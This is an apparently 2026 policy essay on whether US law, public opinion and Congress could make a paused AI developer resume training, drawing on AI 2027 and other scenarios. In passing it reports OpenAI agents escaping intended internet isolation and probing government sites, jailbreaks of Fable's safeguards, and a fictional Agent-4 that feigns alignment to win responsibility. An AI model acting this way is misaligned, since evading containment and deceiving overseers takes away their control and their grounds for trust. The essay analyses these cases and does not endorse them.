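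Some signs suggest that Chinese leaders worry about control of AI as well as competition. ABC News reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control" at a summit in Washington on 25 September. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and the two sides signed nothing binding.

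The United States and China did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports, and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives November as the deadline for its first meeting. Such a channel could be valuable if a memo like OpenBrain's leaked, because American officials would at least know whom to call in Beijing. It also doesn't weaken either country's position in the race, which is probably why they could agree on it. Officials who refused to slow down alone because they feared a reckless Chinese AI should have used the summit to press for a joint slowdown, and there is little sign that Trump did.

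### Whether rivals can bargain

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes a well-known case that rivalry renders voluntary pauses futile. They reject a plan in which countries halt development once tests reveal hazardous abilities such as advanced hacking, because militaries want those abilities. A treaty wouldn't help without some way to check it, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The White House's reaction to Mythos fits this argument fairly well. Officials who found its hacking abilities frightening tried to limit who could use it, not to stop Anthropic from building such models.

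The argument is weaker when the problem is misalignment. A general may want an AI good at hacking, but has no use for one secretly working for itself. If officials believed the memo about Agent-4, they would see it as a threat rather than a weapon they had to give up. But a disloyal AI looks the same from outside as a loyal one, so officials may go on treating both as weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain the race by threatening to sabotage any rival that comes close to a decisive lead, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would have good reason to carry out the threat, because a rival with such a powerful AI could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI and endanger them if it didn't. If this argument is right, a lead is worth less than Bessent thinks, since other countries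 wouldn't let America finish the race undisturbed. Something like this happens at the end of Veld's variant, where drone attacks and nuclear threats push America into a treaty. The obvious weakness is that sabotage depends on knowing how far a secret project has got, and a government that guessed wrong could start a needless war or act too late.

Coxon, however, told interviewers after leaving Anthropic that Chinese researchers are looking at the same problems and that some "mutual slowing" should be easy. The reaction to Amodei's essay suggests otherwise. A hard bargain may still be possible if both governments think the danger applies to them. In that case, the disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is smaller than it looks. They think an unchecked promise to stop would fail, and Plan A uses inspectors and kill switches instead of relying on one.

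Both approaches take time to set up, which is a problem for a country with a two-month lead. If officials first considered a deal when the memo leaked, they would have to decide about Agent-4 long before Plan A's monitoring equipment was ready, unless both countries accepted something as crude as the near-total shutdown in Veld's story.

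## Could a government order a paused company to resume?

An official who can't get a treaty in time and won't accept a smaller lead could try to make a paused company resume. None of the four scenarios shows a government doing this. AI 2027's committee votes on an AI that is already running, Veld's President orders a shutdown, and the companies in Plan A keep training under the deal. In Ruby's story, no official tries to reverse Anthropic's decision to stop.

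The real government had a chance to order a company to resume when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on 25 September 2026, for the second time in three months. Three days later, the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI paused because an agent that was supposed to have no internet access had found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, through a service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

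President Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes", but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) mentions no federal demand that OpenAI resume. According to Semafor, Trump had suggested further controls on AI after the Hugging Face attack, which led to the first pause. This is only weak evidence that Washington would tolerate a longer pause. OpenAI always meant to resume, and it had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, so it would have been a strange time to order the company to resume sooner.

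### The powers in the Defense Production Act

If a President wanted to make a paused company resume work, the obvious law to use would be the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service report (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), describes the Act's two main powers over companies. The President can require a company to accept an order and fulfil it before anyone else's, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

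The US government uses the first power routinely. The Pentagon puts a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract, and agencies used the Act's priority and allocation powers at least 73 times against COVID-19 in a year and a half. Allocation is much rarer. Neenan and Nicastro, relying on a government report from before the pandemic, write that no President had used it since the end of the Cold War. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein counts the redirection of vaccines and test kits during the pandemic as allocation, but agrees that the power is largely untested (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

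An order under the Defense Production Act has to promote "national defense", but this wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because Congress has widened the definition to include energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties now use the law as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to it to lower fuel prices, according to CBS News (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

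A company has some grounds for refusing. Under the Commerce Department's rules, it can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, though the department can override both exceptions. The Act also doesn't cover employment contracts or require anyone to help make chemical or biological weapons unless the President or a cabinet secretary directly authorises it. Neenan and Nicastro list no similar exception for a company that thinks its own product is too dangerous to build.

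The Act also wouldn't fully protect a company that obeyed. The company wouldn't be liable for complying with an order, even one that a court later found invalid, but this protection doesn't cover every injury claim. A developer that warned of a disaster, resumed under orders and then caused one might still have to defend itself against the victims' claims.

The President can't take over a paused company under the Defense Production Act. The Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without using the Act's requisition procedure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. A President who wanted to seize a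 paused AI company would therefore need a different statute. *Youngstown* is less help to a company that receives an order under the surviving parts of the Act, because Congress did authorise some compulsion there, and the dispute would be over how much.

### What a President could demand

In both AI 2027's slowdown ending and Veld's variant, the President uses the Act to make companies sell their computing power. If they had refused, the President would have had a reasonable case for directing how they used their data centres, since the allocation power explicitly covers facilities. A forced sale is harder to defend because it looks a lot like the requisition power that lapsed.

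A President probably wouldn't need ownership. The government can give priority to a contract between two private companies if one of its own priority orders depends on it. The Pentagon could place such an order with OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's purchases from cloud providers could then go ahead of everyone else's. For a provider that already rents out computing power, this would only change which customers it serves first. A lab that uses all its chips itself would have a stronger objection, since it doesn't supply computing power to anybody.

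The government could also make arrangements in advance. Under a programme dating from 1951, airlines commit aircraft for the Pentagon to use in a crisis and get preference for its peacetime business in return. A similar programme for data centres would avoid most of the legal trouble if companies signed up before any disagreement with the government.

All this could make one company's pause much less effective without forcing it to resume training. If Ruby's Anthropic stopped training, some of its chips would be idle, and the government could try to direct them to OpenAI. If it succeeded, Anthropic would lose those chips as well as its lead, and the country would be building dangerous AI almost as fast as before.

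Ordering access to an existing model is also fairly easy if the model is already on sale. In Ruby's scenario, Anthropic still sells Claude, so the government could insist on being served first. Ordering access is harder if the government wants different terms. Rozenshtein considers whether it could demand Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on military use. The government would argue that only the contract has changed, not the model, while Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

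But the model that made the company stop may never have been on sale. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally, so if it had shelved the model, it could have argued that Agent-4 was an item it doesn't supply. With no existing sale, the government would be asking for more than a change in terms.

An order to train a new model has the weakest legal support. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they don't normally produce. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and didn't. Courts have recently been sceptical when the government claims vast powers under ambiguous statutes, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason. The government's best counterargument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing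 critical technology.

Rozenshtein's example of a new product is a version of Claude retrained to remove its safeguards. He compares this to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A New York magistrate judge rejected one of those attempts, but the FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would start from a stronger position here. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training decisions count as expression, which courts haven't settled.

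A paused company would be in a slightly different position from Anthropic in this example. It was training its next model until the pause, so it would struggle to argue that it doesn't do such work. If it had already promised that model to the Pentagon, the government would only be asking it to carry out a contract. But a judge might hesitate to force a company to build something that its own engineers said could escape human control.

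| Demand | Support in law | Dependence on the company's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that a company already rents out | Strong | Low |
| Forced sale of data centres | Uncertain, with broad wording but few precedents | Low |
| Access to a model already on sale | Strong on the usual terms, disputed on others | Moderate |
| Access to a model used only internally | Weaker | Moderate |
| Training a new model | Weakest | High |

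Even a company with a good case might have to resume for a while. Refusing an order can be a crime, so Bullock expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. A court can do that within days, but Agent-4 makes about as much progress in a week as humans would in a year, so if the judge took two weeks, OpenBrain would be about two years further ahead.

An order binds the company, but its researchers can resign without waiting for a judge, and the government can't use the Act to make them sign new employment contracts. They could also stay and work slowly, which officials would find hard to distinguish from the normal difficulty of research. In AI 2027, employee protests are enough to stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's CEO. A few engineers could keep an existing model running or hand over a data centre, but training a better model takes many people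 with rare skills.

Mass resignations become a weaker defence against an order to resume as AI does more of the research. By the end of Veld's story, Elaris has over 300,000 automated researchers, so losing most of the human ones might barely slow the work. A misaligned AI would probably cooperate with the order. Resignations are therefore a better defence in 2026 than they would be at the branch point of AI 2027, where the danger is greater.

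The government could also offer money, since another part of the Act allows loans and purchase commitments to expand the production of critical technology. Ruby guessed that Anthropic's products might support the company for only six to 12 months after a pause. An offer of a few billion dollars in the fifth month of a pause would avoid the questions about compulsion and might be more persuasive than an order.

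### Threats against Anthropic and Nvidia

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's contract prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened both to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Act and use its software anyway. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

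Anthropic held out. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act, according to a later analysis in Lawfare, and chose to punish the company instead. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation then barred defence contractors from using the models in government work, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

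The government therefore never tested whether it could compel a developer. The threat may still have been useful. Baker observes that a government can get results just by having a possible legal power, without invoking it. Other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. But a company willing to lose $200 billion over a pause would probably react more like Anthropic than like those companies.

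Losing the government as a customer also clearly didn't ruin Anthropic. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, though it might have been worth even more without the ban. A boycott would be an even odder response to a pause, because refusing to buy a company's old models would give it no way to earn more by training new ones.

Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that in November Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, discussed using the Act to press the chip designer Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Act doesn't let a President make personnel changes at a private company, but an official told The Washington Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency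 law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

These were only discussions, but the same tactic might work better against a pause than a direct order to train would. The government could threaten a company with disruptive production orders until its board replaced the executive who had stopped the work. The successor could then resume training, and there would be no order to challenge in court. In Kwa's story, the indefinite pause depends on Amodei's decision, so the government might need to have only one person replaced.

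### The fight over Fable

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI 2027 predicted "something like the fight over Fable". That fight began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with more safeguards, meant for the public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls for this purpose.

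Officials had heard of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It adds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Some observers suspected another motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

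The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, then lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) writes that Anthropic, in return for a calmer relationship, promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. Anthropic also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks.

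Alexander's prediction was partly right. In April 2025 he expected hacking to be the first AI ability to frighten governments, and thought they would end up treating AI companies a bit like uranium miners. But he also expected this fear to hurt people who wanted a pause, because America would not want to fall behind China's automated hackers. In June 2026 the fear instead led the government to hold American models back. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and David Sacks complained that restricting access would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the race.

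The Fable order worked within hours because switching a model off is easy and officials can see whether a company has done it. Training a better model takes months, and export controls don't let the government require it. So the dispute is a much better precedent for the shutdown order in Veld's story than for an order to resume.

Officials could still use such an order as a threat. A paused company would depend on selling its existing models, and blocking those sales could make it run out of money in weeks. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. If a future letter were equally vague, a company might struggle to prove that its real purpose was to end a pause. Amodei reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which suggests he doesn't give in easily, but Anthropic had far more revenue then than it would during a pause.

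### The lawsuit against slowing down

Companies that want to pause together also face legal pressure from their customers. Days after Sacks told AI companies that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had made roughly that kind of agreement.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs sued in a federal court in California on 18 September and want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

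The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives saying similar things in public may not amount to one. The essay proposed a process and didn't commit anyone to a particular delay. Amodei had also anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate or to issue a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman was less careful and wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin work. The plaintiffs' lawyers may well quote that statement.

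The plaintiffs' lawyers in the antitrust lawsuit don't want AI companies to race. Their leader, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private agreements. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

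Their theory allows the pause in Ruby's story, because a company that stops alone hasn't agreed anything with its competitors. It also allows a government order that binds every company. The legal risk arises when companies promise each other to stop, which is the kind of pause they would find easiest to accept because none would fall behind. In Kwa's scenario, Anthropic could probably still show its rivals evidence that their models were dangerous, but an agreement with them on how long to pause would be harder to defend. The button for chief executives that one of Kwa's readers suggested would also be difficult to defend legally.

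Winning an antitrust case over a joint pause wouldn't force any company to train a model. A court could award damages and forbid the companies to coordinate, but each could still pause on its own. The threat of a lawsuit would probably have its main effect earlier, when a company's lawyers hear about a proposed joint pause and advise against meeting to discuss it.

The administration could make this pressure stronger or weaker. The Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law, and its chair helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the commission could investigate a joint pause that the White House disliked. A President who supported a pause could instead use the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. As well as letting the government compel companies, the Act allows it to set up voluntary agreements with industry, and Neenan and Nicastro note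 that Congress has made the antitrust protection for some of these permanent. Such an agreement has to help provide for the national defence. A President who believed the memo about Agent-4 could easily argue that a pause would do so, and the Act might then protect the companies that paused from antitrust action.

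## Whether public anger and Congress would change the decision

The law gives a President several ways to help or obstruct a pause, and which he uses may depend on what he thinks voters will accept. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes for caution partly because of public pressure. For public pressure to have this effect in reality, people have to hear about the dangerous AI, blame it or the company that built it, and want it stopped, not just want help with its effects. Then Congress has to act, or the President has to give in, before someone else decides the outcome.

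### The same anger in both endings

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, public hostility builds for about a year before the vote. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. After the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the backlash. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority.

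All this happens before the story splits, so it can't explain why the committee votes for caution in only one of the endings. Explaining the difference requires a further assumption about how easily public opinion sways the members.

Small differences in that assumption matter a lot. If six members initially want to continue, each has a 20% chance of giving in to public pressure, and nobody switches the other way, there is about a 34% chance that at least two give in, which is the number needed for the committee to slow down. If each member has a 40% chance of giving in, that rises to 77%. But if three of the six are executives who ignore the public, and only the three officials have that 40% chance, it falls to 35%. Readers can't tell which of these cases describes OpenBrain's committee. These figures also treat the members' decisions as independent, which they wouldn't really be, since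 the members would all be reading the same news.

Even the officials would have little immediate reason to fear voters, because the next federal election after October 2027 is in November 2028. In the race ending, that is about a year after humans lose their last plausible chance of keeping control.

Congress also does fairly little in the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, where an unelected committee makes the decision to slow down. The President and OpenBrain's CEO announce that they are taking safety very seriously, which satisfies nobody. Some people want AI shut down completely, others want to race faster, and activists talk about a basic income. Congress ends up passing a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs, much like the ones during COVID.

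### What voters want

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei called for slower progress (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The September warnings probably didn't produce this result. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls by an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes an Ipsos survey from March in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. It also includes a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred slowing it down. The wording differs, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, so the drop from 72% to 66% doesn't show that concern has fallen.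 But a majority has apparently favoured slowing down since 2023, and AI development sped up anyway.

A voter who wants AI to slow down may not want a company to switch off its best model. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. OpenBrain's CEO could honestly tell the eight in ten that he agreed with them, because his compromise of adding monitoring while continuing at almost full speed is in some sense a careful approach.

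Polls that mention the downside of caution are more useful here. In February 2026, Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters about AI rules that might cause America to lose its lead, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that they consistently chose the rules. The AP-NORC results are consistent with this. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. If OpenBrain's committee had represented voters, the argument about DeepCent would probably have had much less influence.

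However, voters don't seem to care about AI nearly as much as they do in the story. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In August and September 2026, about 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, according to *Most Important Problem*, compared with the 20% who name AI in the scenario. The comparison is rough because Gallup has no separate category for AI, and somebody who expects to lose their job to it might say "unemployment". Still, the share was this low even after OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face.

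People sound far more worried when asked directly. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) describes in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. I suspect many politicians have learned to discount answers like these, because voters can call an issue urgent without giving anything up for it.

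The real public's dislike of AI is closer to what the story depicts. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken around the start of March, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). That is a net rating of −20, against −35 for the fictional OpenBrain, though the two aren't quite comparable because one is for a technology and the other for a company.

Much of this dislike has little to do with misalignment. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that by July the push for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among Democrats. A moratorium would slow AI eventually, but Agent-4 already has the data centres it needs.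 Politicians can also respond to these complaints with retraining or cheaper electricity while leaving the most dangerous model running, which is roughly what the White House does in AI 2027 two months before the leak.

### The employees' letter

Pressure can also come from AI workers, who know more about AI than voters do. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

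The signatories of the statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* requested American support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later. OpenAI backed the statement as a company, which it could do without changing any of its plans.

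The letter makes one part of AI 2027 look incomplete. In the story's October, employees protest only against replacing OpenBrain's CEO, whereas many real employees, including senior ones, openly signed a warning about the race. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories on the first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, were anonymous. If almost a quarter of signatories wouldn't put their names to a fairly mild request that some of their own bosses had signed, probably few employees would leak a memo.

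While the employees were asking Washington for help, the main legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to work together until safety research caught up, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The request was reasonable, since state legislators can't do much about a national race, but two weeks later the companies were being sued for allegedly doing something similar.

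### Congress after the September warnings

Senators had three AI bills to choose from when Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes Kennedy's bill, a ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wanted, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators didn't expect any of the three to advance.

On 16 September, Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). One objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone. But Kennedy had chosen the shortcut because he saw no other way to pass the bill. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety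 window is closing*, that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterm elections, and probably also in the short session after them.

The bill wouldn't have helped much with Agent-4, because it put companies in control of the switch. OpenBrain's leaders could already turn Agent-4 off, and the decision reaches a committee because they are reluctant to. Sanders's ban would go much further. The newer proposal to require government approval before a release wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. There is little sign of any bill that would let the government make a paused company restart, so a President who wanted that would have to rely on the Defense Production Act.

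*Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, two days after Kennedy's attempt, the House had gone home early and wasn't due back until after the midterms. By the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified only one measure that Congress might plausibly pass before the elections, a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. AI 2027 depicts Congress investigating furiously and then sending out cheques, which looks quite realistic by comparison.

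Part of the problem may be that neither party expects to gain much. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg centre, sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach. AI could therefore be an important issue in 2028, as it is in Plan A, but that would be too late to influence a committee vote in October 2027.

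### Whether the President would give way

Voters can also put pressure on the President directly, but so far with little success. In May, Trump backed away from an executive order on AI after tech billionaires objected, even though many of his supporters favoured regulation, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lawfare called the order about as mild as a serious response to the risks of advanced AI could be. Trump signed an order the following month, but it set up only voluntary testing.

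A few well-connected people therefore had more influence over the timing than a large majority of voters did. OpenBrain's executives would have even more influence, since they sit on the committee. By late September, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but he still opposed a slowdown.

He did sign the safety accord with six companies on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay and five weeks before the midterms. Public concern may well have contributed. If so, it led to an accord that voters could see and that left the companies free to set their own pace. The CEO's compromise would give a President under pressure over Agent-4 a similar option.

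### Weeks in the stories, months in Washington

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| AI 2027: from the leak to the vote | Less than a month |
| Veld's variant: from the leak to the shutdown order | Less than a month |
| Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic complied within hours |
| From OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack to the safety accord | Ten weeks |
| The House's absence before the midterms | More than six weeks |
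| Super Intelligence Force's period for working out its approach | 120 days |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill | Not law after more than a year |

The House was away for longer than OpenBrain's committee takes to form, hear both sides and vote. If the Super Intelligence Force had started its 120 days when the memo leaked, it would have finished in early 2028, when superintelligence already exists in the race ending. Only the executive branch has acted as fast as the scenarios require, and it used a power it already had.

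Congress could still affect the decision without passing a law. Subpoenas can force executives to testify within weeks, and a hearing might persuade a nervous member of the committee making the decision that continuing would end their career. AI 2027 is plausible on this point. But a company can also use a televised hearing to promise more monitoring.

### What a disaster might change

A visible disaster could make the government move much faster, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX during Trump's first term. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Three days later, Trump announced that the United States was grounding all 737 MAX planes, and the Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency order. The planes stayed grounded for 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing, one of America's most important exporters.

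The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good reason not to treat September's inaction as proof that Washington can't act. But the grounding came only after a second crash, in March 2019. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and U.S. airlines had kept flying the model for more than four months. The Federal Aviation Administration acted once wreckage and satellite data suggested that the two crashes were alike. It also had clear authority to ground a plane, and airlines had other planes to fly. Congress didn't pass its main reform of aircraft certification until December 2020, 21 months after the second crash.

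An AI disaster would probably speed up the executive branch more than Congress, so the testing law that follows the hospital deaths in Veld's variant is harder to believe than the President's order. Officials would also need an authority like the one that lets them ground planes. The order on Fable came close, but it restricted foreigners' access to the models and didn't forbid a company's American staff to keep using one internally.

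A disaster that visibly kills people is more likely to come from a less capable or more careless AI than from one like Agent-4. The AI Futures Project points out that Agent-4 has no reason to do anything dramatic, because as long as it looks aligned it will get more responsibility and the chance to design its successor. If the government suspended the model that caused the disaster, it might move that model's customers to Agent-4 because Agent-4 seemed better behaved.
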